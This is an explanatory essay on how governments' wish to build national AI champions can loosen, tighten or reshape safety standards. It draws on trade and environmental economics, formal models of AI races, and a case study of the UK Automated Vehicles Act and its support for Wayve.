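# National industrial strategy as a driver of AI safety standards

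## Industrial strategy, safety standards and how governments set them

Governments both promote and regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence. To help these companies grow at home, governments offer them money, computing power, public contracts and help with permits. They also decide how safe a product has to be before the public can use it, and who pays when it causes harm. Governments have long had both roles with cars, aircraft and medicines, and they now have both with AI, sometimes within a single ministry.

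In February 2026, for example, the British Business Bank, which is wholly owned by the UK government, invested £25 million in Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, as part of a $1.2 billion funding round. In May the Department for Business and Trade (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding with Wayve, with economic growth and road safety among its aims. The department is also one of seven bodies that jointly deliver the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. These bodies are working out how to approve self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, and the programme's objectives also include making the country "the trialling destination of choice for industry". Another of the seven, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, has announced £18.5 million for a "sovereign UK supply chain".

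None of this shows that anyone has pressured an inspector. Global Trade Alert's *United Kingdom* (2026), an entry in a database of state interventions in trade, puts the stake at $33.7 million, which is under 3% of the round. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no public money. But the department and Wayve also agreed to share what they learn from passenger services to inform British regulation, so a company partly owned by a state bank will supply some of the evidence behind the state's rules. This may be sensible, because few people outside the industry know how these vehicles behave on a wet roundabout, and officials would write worse rules without talking to people who do. The arrangement could also lead to rules that fit one company's product, and the facts so far are compatible with both possibilities.

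### Industrial strategy and national champions

Industrial strategy, which economists usually call industrial policy, is a government's effort to build up chosen industries at home through money, purchasing, infrastructure or rules. The OECD's *Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Subsidies are the familiar tool, but *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) also counts exemptions from particular regulations, and the OECD includes product standards. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also includes regulation in its definition of AI industrial policy.

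If every rule that helps a local industry counts as industrial policy, then industrial policy shapes safety rules by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Avoiding this means separating what ministers said they wanted, what the rule requires, who gained, and what else could explain the result. Even then, it is hard to infer why a government chose a rule. Juhász and colleagues argue that correlations alone cannot show whether a government is serving lobbyists or pursuing development, because the two look the same in the data. They are writing about economic performance, but the same problem applies to safety rules. If a government favours a company and regulates it leniently, the company may have captured the regulator, or officials may have honestly judged its product safe.

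They also view the close contact between state and firms more favorably than most critics do. Borrowing the sociologist Peter Evans's term "embedded autonomy", they describe an alternative to top-down regulation in which officials and companies work out problems together over many rounds. Whether the officials keep their autonomy needs to be checked in each country.

A national champion is a company based in the country whose success the government treats as a policy goal, whether or not the state owns part of it. Governments create or protect champions by giving them aid, encouraging domestic mergers or blocking foreign takeovers, according to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009). Industrial strategy need not involve champions; a research tax credit, for example, can be open to every firm. The OECD secretariat thought the evidence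 for champions weak, and saw no sign that foreign-owned companies bring a country fewer benefits than domestic ones. It was writing for competition authorities, who were likely to agree. Juhász and colleagues find the newer research more favourable to industrial policy in general, but that finding does not directly support champions.

In April 2026 Rachel Reeves, the UK finance minister, spoke openly of "supporting strategic national champions" in the government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The occasion was the first round of support from Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund for British AI companies. Besides capital, visas and supercomputer time, the fund advertises regulatory help, in the form of "routes into new approaches to regulation".

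What a government wants from a safety rule depends a good deal on where it starts. Some governments already host a leading firm. The United States is home to most of the front-running AI companies, and California to the self-driving company Waymo. Others hope to grow one, as France does with the model developer Mistral and Britain with Wayve. And some would be content for foreign firms to invest, build and hire. Margaret Thatcher's government, no friend of industrial planning, courted Japanese car makers with financial incentives, as Juhász and colleagues recall. American states do something similar with companies from elsewhere in the country. CSIS's *AI Strategies and Autonomous Vehicles Development*, a 2021 paper from a Washington think tank, describes Ohio promising self-driving companies resources and a friendly regulatory environment, and Virginia hoping that having no specific rules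 at all would draw them in. (Cruise, then a self-driving company with an obvious interest in such offers, paid for the paper.)

A host government has an existing business to protect, one growing a company has to give it time to develop, and one seeking investment has to worry that the investor will choose a neighbouring country. One country can be in more than one of these positions. Britain backs Wayve, while Morningstar's *Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech* reports that Waymo is also planning a driverless service in London. Ownership can make a country's position even less clear. The AI laboratory DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, and Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the British AI safety taskforce, has asked whether the country should buy it back.

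### Strictness and design

The strictness of a safety rule is how much safety it requires and how hard the authority enforces it. Its design sets out who must prove what, to whom and when, and who is liable afterwards. A government can change either without changing the other.

Lead in toys illustrates the difference. After a wave of recalls in 2007, Congress passed a law that now caps lead at 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products, and at 90 in their paint. Makers must support their claim of compliance with tests from a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes how both independent laboratories and "firewalled" ones, which a toy maker owns but must insulate from company pressure, can qualify.

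The firewall clause lets a big manufacturer with its own laboratories do its testing in-house, saving the fee that a small manufacturer still has to pay outsiders. The lead limit would be the same without the clause.

Claims Journal (2009) reported that Mattel, the biggest American toy maker, lobbied hard for the clause and that seven of its laboratories became the first to get firewalled status that year. Outside tests cost from several hundred dollars to many thousands. A year later, Jill Chuckas, who made baby bibs and blankets at home in Connecticut, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that testing costs could crush her business and that the exemption was going to the wrong company. Mattel and its subsidiary accounted for six of the 2007 recalls, covering more than two million toys. Mattel blamed those recalls on outside vendors, not its laboratories.

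The two versions are equally strict on paper, but in practice that depends on whether a company's own laboratory detects as much lead as an independent one. The commission accepted that Mattel's would protect children at least as well. But GAO found in 2026 that the commission had only recently begun to analyse violations data for maker-owned laboratories, and was not doing so for independent or government ones, so it had little basis for a comparison. The design of a testing rule can therefore affect how strict it is even when the lead limit stays the same. Enforcement can too. In 2009, for example, the commission put off enforcing some of the testing requirements for a year.

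### The forms a safety regime can take

Under pre-approval, an authority must accept a product before anyone may sell or use it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority acts afterwards if it does not. European authorities check a new type of vehicle against the standards before it reaches the market, while American makers certify their own. In a 1994 letter to a German sunroof maker, the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), confirmed that a maker could certify window glass without any tests, provided it had exercised "due care". The regulator has run its own compliance tests since 1968.

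Pre-approval is not always stricter than self-certification. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, published by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, shows that Europe, which uses pre-approval, requires drowsiness warnings, speed assistance and much else that America does not. But ETSC rates the self-certified American standard for automatic emergency braking in passenger cars as more stringent, although that standard will not apply until September 2029 and faces a court case first. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US car makers and so has an interest in the matter, has argued that many companies find the American system harder to satisfy because the regulator can pick any new vehicle for testing. Still, a maker without an official approval to point to has more reason to leave a margin above the required standard. Self-certification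 is clearly faster. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* defends it as cheaper and quicker than government-mandated testing, which most benefits companies that have a product ready.

An operating permit covers a company and its service, much as a taxi licence does. The authority can limit the service to certain streets or hours, and can revoke the permit. American states use permits for self-driving vehicles, in addition to federal self-certification. According to CSIS, California had allowed seven companies, three of them Chinese, to test without a driver by 2021.

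Under a liability system, a company may put a product into use without prior approval, and courts and insurers settle compensation if someone gets hurt. Governments must decide whether the person in the seat, the vehicle's owner or the software maker is liable for a crash. Some American states also require insurance before testing, which CSIS found ranged from $1 million to $5 million per vehicle. That sum is minor for a subsidiary of a large group but significant for a start-up.

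AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced models. Their testing is mostly voluntary, meaning that they need the developer's consent and usually have no power to stop a model's release. In the AI Now Institute's collection of essays, Matt Davies warned that the British institute could end up as "the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Voluntary testing can still find faults that a developer missed.

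Most regulatory regimes combine several approaches. For a driverless taxi in California, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets safety standards, the state issues a permit to operate it, and the courts can decide who is liable if it causes harm.

### Levels of driving automation and frontier models

The law has to specify which machines it covers. For vehicles, most governments start from a scale that the engineering body SAE International published in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The wording below follows the plain-language version in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*.

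| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout and stays responsible |
| 3 | Drives | Stays available and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives, within set limits | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Drives on any road, in any conditions | Rides as a passenger |

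The most important legal boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3, where the system takes over the whole driving task from the person. A robotaxi is a passenger service that uses Level 4 vehicles, and a trial with a safety driver on board is supervised. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives, so a bad Level 4 system can be far more dangerous than a good Level 2 one. Companies also sell systems at more than one level. Wayve plans robotaxi trials with Uber and, from 2027, cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises. Those cars are labelled "L2+", which is not a level on the scale.

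A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most capable" doesn't work as a legal test, lawmakers often use the amount of computation that went into training the model instead. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would face extra duties under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but none under California's 2025 law on frontier models, which begins at 10²⁶.

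A developer can calculate the computation needed to train a model before training starts, but can't test the model until it exists. More computation has generally meant more capability. It is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies without a special exemption. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, a small model can be trained on a large one's answers, and a model can gain ability by computing for longer when it responds, which the training figure doesn't include. The choice of threshold also benefits some developers over others, since one set just above a domestic developer's largest model exempts that developer.

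### Why self-driving vehicles make a useful comparison

Few governments have rules for frontier models, and those rules are new. Self-driving vehicles are AI products that many authorities have regulated for years. Nevada passed the first American law on them in 2011, and by 2021 at least 21 Chinese cities had issued rules, by CSIS's count. The product also varies little between countries. Wayve reports that in 2025 it drove a single model in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan. When two governments set different requirements for the same software, the software cannot explain the difference. That leaves fewer possible explanations than usual, among them local traffic, legal tradition and the wish to please an investor.

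Crashes can also be counted, since a collision has a time, a place and often a police report. In the United States, NHTSA monitors self-driving vehicles through a standing order that requires companies to report crashes. If a government loosens its rules to win investment and people get hurt as a result, the injuries should eventually appear in the figures. Harm from language models is harder to see and trace, which limits how far the lessons from self-driving vehicles apply to them.

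## How the wish for a national champion can loosen, tighten or reshape a standard

A government that wants a company to succeed can use a safety rule to help it. Loosening the rule saves the company money, while tightening it can make foreign buyers trust the product. The government can also keep the rule equally strict but write it around the company's own technology, or in a way that costs its rivals more. Most of the theory comes from environmental economics, where researchers have long argued about whether countries that compete for trade end up with dirtier air. It applies fairly well to AI, because a company that skimps on safety testing, like one that skimps on chimney filters, saves money while other people bear part of the harm.

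### Loosening a rule to cut the champion's costs

Exporters earn little above their costs when many small firms compete, but they can earn large profits when a few firms share a world market. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, showed that each producing country then has a reason to subsidise its firm to capture more of the profits, and that the countries end up jointly worse off when they all do so. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, extended the idea to pollution rules. Weakening a standard lowers a firm's costs much as a subsidy does, so a government may deliberately choose a standard so weak that preventing a little more pollution would cost less than the damage that pollution does.

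A small example illustrates the incentive. Two firms, one in country A and one in country B, sell the same product to buyers in a third country. Each decides how much to make, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If a firm's cost per unit is cᵢ and its rival's is cⱼ, it does best to sell (12 − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. A lax safety rule leaves the unit cost at 0, and a strict one raises it to 3.

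With lax rules in both countries, each firm earns 16. With strict rules in both, each earns 9. If only one country is strict, its firm sells 2 units and earns 4, while the firm in the lax country sells 5 and earns 25. Suppose also that a lax rule causes harm worth 10 in the country that adopts it, and a strict rule causes none. Subtracting the harm from the profit gives each government's result:

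| | B is lax | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 15, B gets 4 |
| **A is strict** | A gets 4, B gets 15 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

Country A does better with a lax rule whatever B does, getting 6 instead of 4 if B is lax and 15 instead of 9 if B is strict. The same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 6 each, though they would have got 9 each if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if officials in both countries are honest and care about safety.

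The outcome depends on the size of the harm. If it is above 16, a strict rule is better in every case, because even the 25 that a lone lax country earns no longer makes up for the harm. If it is below 7, both countries are better off lax and there is no dilemma. Between 12 and 16, each country does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so when one tightens its rule, the other loosens. *Environment and trade* (Sturm and Ulph, 2002), a review of this literature, describes the same pattern in models of emission limits and warns that an international minimum standard may therefore fail to make every country stricter.

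Buyers can also reverse the result. If they will pay 3 more for a product certified under a strict rule, the premium cancels the extra cost. The strict country's firm then earns 16 whatever the neighbour does, and its government avoids the harm. With harm at 10, a premium of only 1.2 is enough to make strict rules the better choice.

The way firms compete also affects whether a government helps its own firm by loosening or tightening a standard. If firms choose quantities, the firm with lower costs expands and its rival retreats, so a looser standard can help. If they sell slightly different products and compete on price, a firm whose costs fall cuts its price, its rival does the same, and both lose. A government can then help its firm by making the rule a little too strict, so that the firm raises its price and the rival follows. If the rule starts out balancing cost against harm, tightening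 it slightly leaves the country almost no worse off, so even a small gain from higher prices is worth having. Barrett found that strong standards can be a government's best choice under some forms of competition, and Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, found that governments acting strategically set too tough a policy when firms compete on price. It isn't obvious which case fits AI companies, because they commit to data centres years ahead, which is a choice of quantity, and then undercut one another on price.

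The example leaves out several things. Nobody in A or B buys the product, whereas real governments answer to people who ride in the cars and want cheap fares. All the harm in the example stays at home, but someone can misuse an AI model anywhere. If a lax rule causes harm of 20 and half of it falls abroad, the government counts only 10 and stays lax. The example also omits lobbying. A government that listens mainly to the firm will give more weight to the 25 than to the 10. Finally, the example assumes both governments know exactly how large the harm is. With a new technology it could be 5 or 50, and the company, which usually knows most about it, has a reason to give the lower figure.

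The form of a rule can matter as much as these omissions. In *Strategic Environmental Policy under Free Trade with Transboundary Pollution* (2007), countries avoid a race to the bottom if they set fixed pollution quotas, but generally fall into one if they let firms trade permits across borders.

Economists have found little sign of deliberately lax rules in practice. Sturm and Ulph concluded that the evidence was thin, and pointed out that governments have an incentive to set such rules only where they cannot use trade policy to help their firms. Barrett himself found that a subsidy for exports or research helps firms more efficiently than a weak standard. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), a survey of the research on globalisation and regulation, reports that studies agree environmental rules have had little effect on where firms locate, partly because complying costs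 most firms so little.

That evidence is only partly reassuring for AI. Pollution control is a modest expense for a factory, but a year's delay could ruin a start-up that has yet to earn anything. Vogel and Kagan cite work by Debora Spar and David Yoffie suggesting that races to the bottom are most likely where companies can move cheaply and leave little behind. A company testing thirty cars can move them to the next state within a day, which is impossible with a chemical plant. Governments may also keep their rules unchanged but hold back from the stricter ones their citizens want, and no study of this kind can observe that directly.

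The best sign that the wish for a national champion has loosened a standard is that officials drop or postpone a requirement they still estimate would prevent more harm than it costs, and do so while a company is deciding where to invest. If they have lowered their estimate of the harm, that is enough to explain the change.

### Tightening a rule to win trust or force innovation

The political scientist David Vogel called the opposite movement the "California effect". A company that exports to a large market with strict rules has to meet them. Once it has paid for the redesign, it would rather make one version of its product than two, so it asks its own government to adopt the same standard. A stricter rule at home also hurts domestic competitors that never exported and haven't redesigned their products.

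According to Vogel and Kagan, a strict foreign market is most likely to raise standards at home when it is large, when it is the company's main export market and much stricter than its home market, and when complying costs little compared with the sales at stake. The rule also has to concern the product itself. Steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so an importing country has little control over how foreign producers make it. The same distinction should matter for AI. An authority can test how a car brakes, but it cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer kept the model secure during training. Foreign markets are therefore more likely to raise vehicle standards than to tighten rules about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

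Cars provide the best evidence for the effect. In the 1980s Germany pressed the European Community for stricter exhaust limits. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, recount that German manufacturers were already building cars for the stricter American market, and that the new limits gave them an advantage over some European rivals. But the German public was also alarmed about acid rain, which would by itself explain the demand. Perkins and Neumayer's own statistical study found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, and that foreign investment in their car industries makes stricter standards more likely. The effect does not seem to be general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*,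 studied American states' spending on cutting pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the other states.

A government can also tighten a rule to push its companies into a new technology before foreign rivals. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-made standards lead firms to discover improvements, which they called "innovation offsets", and that studies ignoring these overestimate the cost of regulation. California had a similar aim when it promoted electric cars, partly to compete better in the world car market, according to a state working group's plan cited by ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport.

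The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that such savings are real but tiny. American spending on pollution control came to $102 billion in 1992, and the estimated offsets to less than $2 billion, or about two cents on the dollar, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*. Firms may recover more of what they spend on safety than on clean air, because a taxi passenger benefits directly from a safer ride and so may well pay the kind of premium that reversed the example above.

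The clearest sign of this kind of tightening is a champion that publicly supports a stricter rule it can already meet, especially if ministers talk about exports or public trust when they announce the rule. An accident or public scare shortly beforehand could explain the rule instead.

### Fitting a rule to the champion's technology

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive rules, which specify the technology or procedure a company must use, from performance-based rules, which specify a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules give a government more room to favour one company. If a law requires laser sensors on every self-driving car, a company that already fits them pays nothing extra, while one that relies on cameras has to redesign its vehicle. A rule that required only a low crash rate would treat both companies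 alike. The clause that let Mattel test toys in its own laboratories favoured one company in a similar way.

Companies can influence such choices through the innovations they develop and disclose. Puller (2006) modelled a firm whose innovations affect the standard that a regulator later sets. If the firm demonstrates a safer design, the regulator may require it of everyone, which raises the firm's own future costs but may raise its rivals' costs more. The firm's incentive to innovate and show the result depends on which effect is larger. A regulator that learns about the technology mainly from one champion is therefore likely to hear about the improvements that the champion would welcome as legal requirements.

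A standard may have been shaped to favor a national champion if it requires a method the champion already uses when officials could have required a result instead. This is weak evidence on its own, because often only one company has shown that any method works, and a cautious regulator will naturally require what it has seen working. The suspicion is stronger if other companies offered evidence for a different method and the regulator refused to consider it.

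### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from an expensive rule if complying costs its competitors even more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with the older tactic of selling at a loss to drive competitors out. Selling at a loss costs the large firm money immediately, and it can only hope to earn the money back later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, and a mandatory product standard can do this while being "virtually costless to the predator".

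Salop and Scheffman worked out when the strategy pays for a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. Let σ be the dominant firm's share of the market, ε the responsiveness of buyers to price, and εₛ the responsiveness of the small firms' supply. The dominant firm is sure to gain if

(rise in its own average cost) ÷ (rise in rivals' marginal cost) < 1 ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)).

With a market share of 60%, ε at 1 and εₛ at 2, the right-hand side is about 0.44. A rule that adds $10 to a rival's unit cost therefore benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than $4.40 to the firm's own unit cost. When buyers have few alternatives, ε is low, and the firm can gain even from a rule that adds more than this to its own cost.

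In the earlier example of two exporting firms, suppose the country where they sell adopts a rule that costs the first firm cᵢ per unit and the second cⱼ. The first firm's profit rises whenever cᵢ is less than half of cⱼ. If the rule costs it 1 per unit and its rival 3, its profit rises from 16 to 18.8. So a company's support for strict regulation is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety, and a government can burden foreign firms while looking tougher than its neighbours.

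Historians and economists have found that the wish to help domestic firms also shapes environmental law. *Liberal Environmentalism*, a history of European vehicle emission standards, describes liberal environmentalism as an effort to build a single market with standards that favoured European firms and restricted foreign ones. Sturm and Ulph describe a typical dispute, in which a country says its new product rule protects consumers and exporters call it a disguised trade barrier. Europe and the United States spent a decade in court over hormones in American beef. A rule can both protect consumers and act as a trade barrier. Vogel and Kagan use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances between campaigners who sincerely want a rule and companies that expect to profit from it.

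One way to judge whether a rule is a precaution or a barrier to outsiders is to check how much safety its burdensome part adds. A requirement is suspicious if it costs outsiders a lot, costs the champion little and prevents few injuries. But a rule may also be expensive for a foreign company simply because the company's product is more dangerous.

### Two formal models of AI safety

Two groups of researchers have modeled AI development. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how safety changes when a government or a supplier changes the price of computing power. In their model, developers race for a single prize, and each buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster that hurts them all.

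Performance improves with the computation spent on it at a rate β, and safety at a rate α. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable: 1% more performance lowers safety by θ%. If the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are equal, a 1% gain in performance has to lower safety by more than 1%. When this condition holds, making computing cheaper for everybody makes the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues suspect that θ is low for self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that performs well but isn't safe.

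In their model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy often raises the risk. Where safety and performance conflict strongly, helping a laggard catch up makes both developers cut corners on safety, so subsidising the more productive one is safer. On this model, a government that lifts its national champion from a distant third place to a close second may raise the risk of disaster.

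The model includes no safety rules. The developers in it cannot leave the race, and they know everything about one another except, in some versions, how hard safety is to achieve. Jensen and colleagues found their results by computing examples, so the results show what can happen under the stated assumptions but give little evidence of how often it does.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a safety rule and ask which company should bear it. A "generalist" builds an AI model and brings it to some level of safety. A "specialist", such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own improvements, at a cost that rises with the square of its effort.

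In the simplest case of Laufer and colleagues' model, every cost and revenue figure is set to 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The generalist can then stop investing, because the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway and still makes a small profit. The product ends up at 0.49, which is less safe than with no rule. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so in the worst case the rule reduces safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule with this effect exists for any division of the revenue in which neither company takes it all.

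A rule on both companies can do much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more but could not trust it to, and the rule requires both to do so. This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation other than harming rivals, which makes such requests harder to interpret as attacks.

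Laufer and colleagues model one chain of companies under one regulator, with no foreign competitor. Their work still shows how a government can favour a champion without appearing to. A government that wants to protect its model developer can put the legal duties on the businesses that use the model, and announce that it has regulated AI. In many of the cases they examined, the model developer is better off under such a rule.

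### The argument over racing and deregulation

Clark and Hadfield warned in 2020 that governments might slow or give up national AI rules to stay competitive, which they called a collective action problem. By 2025 some politicians were recommending that governments do this. At a summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the speech as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

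Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the sacrifice brings none of the promised benefits. The lead does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Deregulation does not reliably speed up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Deregulation also leaves the country less secure, first against disinformation and cyberattacks, later against biological weapons, and eventually against AI systems that nobody can control.

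Abiri makes a stronger claim than the prisoner's dilemma his title suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by being lax, and only an agreement can help. Abiri says that a country loses by deregulating even if its rivals do the same. In the worked example, his claim means that the harm is above 16, or that the lone lax country never collects its 25. His argument about security supports the first possibility, and his argument that leads are short-lived supports the second. His evidence on innovation is weaker. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, but both companies also had substantial government money. A 2017 review that he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. These findings are good reason to doubt that regulation ruins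 an industry, but they give much less reason to expect regulation to create one.

Other opponents of the race argument start from the opposite premise, that America's lead is large. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written when Chinese chatbots were plainly worse than ChatGPT, argued that America could adopt safety rules and still stay ahead. If the lead has since become small, that argument fails and Abiri's becomes stronger.

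The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be valuable. Strict rules at home do not protect a country from a dangerous model built elsewhere, so it may matter a great deal who is ahead and how hurried they are. Jensen and colleagues' model supports the value of a lead only when the lead is large, because a developer that is far ahead can take the time to be careful. In the same model, a narrow lead like the one in Abiri's figures tends to make everybody less careful.

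Even a government that accepts the reply does not have to lower its standards. It can give its champion cheap computing power and research money, which Barrett's work suggests would help more efficiently than a weak rule. Delays caused by a rule, such as a long wait for approval, are harder to offset because a subsidy cannot restore the lost time.

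## The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

Of the burdens on self-driving car companies, British ministers have tried hardest to reduce long waits for approval. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the full regime will not apply until the second half of 2027. In 2025 ministers brought one part forward so that companies could carry passengers without a driver well before then. Over the following year a state bank invested in Wayve, and the government signed an agreement with the company. There is more evidence that ministers set the safety benchmark low to speed up deployment than that they wrote the rules to favour Wayve.

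### How the Act works

A self-driving vehicle first needs type approval, the check against technical and environmental standards that any new model of car goes through. Nobody can register the vehicle without it, according to *Why is the AV Act important?*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The vehicle then needs authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport, who decides whether it passes the "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no person is watching the vehicle or its surroundings, ready to step in at once. It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The Act therefore allows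 for some crashes and offences, and the minister judges how many are acceptable. The minister must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles, which carries a lot of weight but is not binding.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the car maker or the software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information. Some vehicles also have a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over on request, roughly as in Level 3 automation. While the system is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives.

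A vehicle without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, also needs a licensed operator to deal with problems during the journey. The operator and the self-driving entity can be different companies. If Wayve supplied the software and Uber ran the service, Wayve might be responsible for a missed red light and Uber for a passenger stranded in a tunnel.

Once vehicles are on the road, the government must monitor the whole fleet and publish an annual report. It can fine companies and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate crashes to find the causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. Injured people claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then claim against the company at fault.

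The Act combines pre-approval with policing afterwards, but the company itself supplies much of the evidence in a safety case. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of replies to a summer 2025 call for evidence, records the complaint that officials would depend too heavily on these documents without enough independent scrutiny. Some respondents thought the plan compared badly with how the state licenses human drivers or regulates medicines.

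### From three options to "careful and competent"

The Act leaves open how safe a self-driving vehicle must be. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, spent four years reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles and reported in January 2022. They considered three benchmarks for a self-driving car: being as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

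These benchmarks can differ widely. Suppose drivers have 1,000 serious crashes over a certain distance, and drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of that distance but have 400 of the crashes. Everyone else has 600 crashes over the remaining nine tenths, equivalent to 667 over the full distance. A self-driving fleet with 900 crashes over the full distance would be safer than the average driver but much less safe than a careful one. A fleet that never caused a crash would have only the crashes that other people caused.

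Everyone who replied to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the Secretary of State to publish a safety standard. Leaving the decision to a minister is sensible because it concerns how much risk the public will accept, but it also gave the decision to a member of a government that wants the industry to grow.

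Boris Johnson's government had already settled on a safety standard by August 2022. The Department for Transport's consultation *Self-driving vehicles* (2022) proposed holding the vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, because the law already expects this of human drivers and because such a driver is safer than the average. Of those who replied, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some critics asked for a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

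Parliament then set a minimum safety standard. According to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act, the statement of safety principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The government could still choose a higher standard.

It has so far declined to do so. In June 2026 it published a draft statement in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), that sets the benchmark at "equivalent to", the lowest level the Act allows. Under its ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

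1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

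The principles describe behaviour but do not specify a crash rate. They also do not cover the moment when a car returns control to a person, which the government intends to address elsewhere in the regime.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve a final statement before it can take effect, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to consult businesses, road users and road safety organisations. ITS UK, an industry association, supported the draft in its September *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). No final statement had appeared by early December 2026.

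### Why the government did not go higher

In *Automated vehicles*, the government gave three reasons for keeping the standard at the minimum: there is no agreed way to measure a higher one, a higher one would depart from international rules, and it would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

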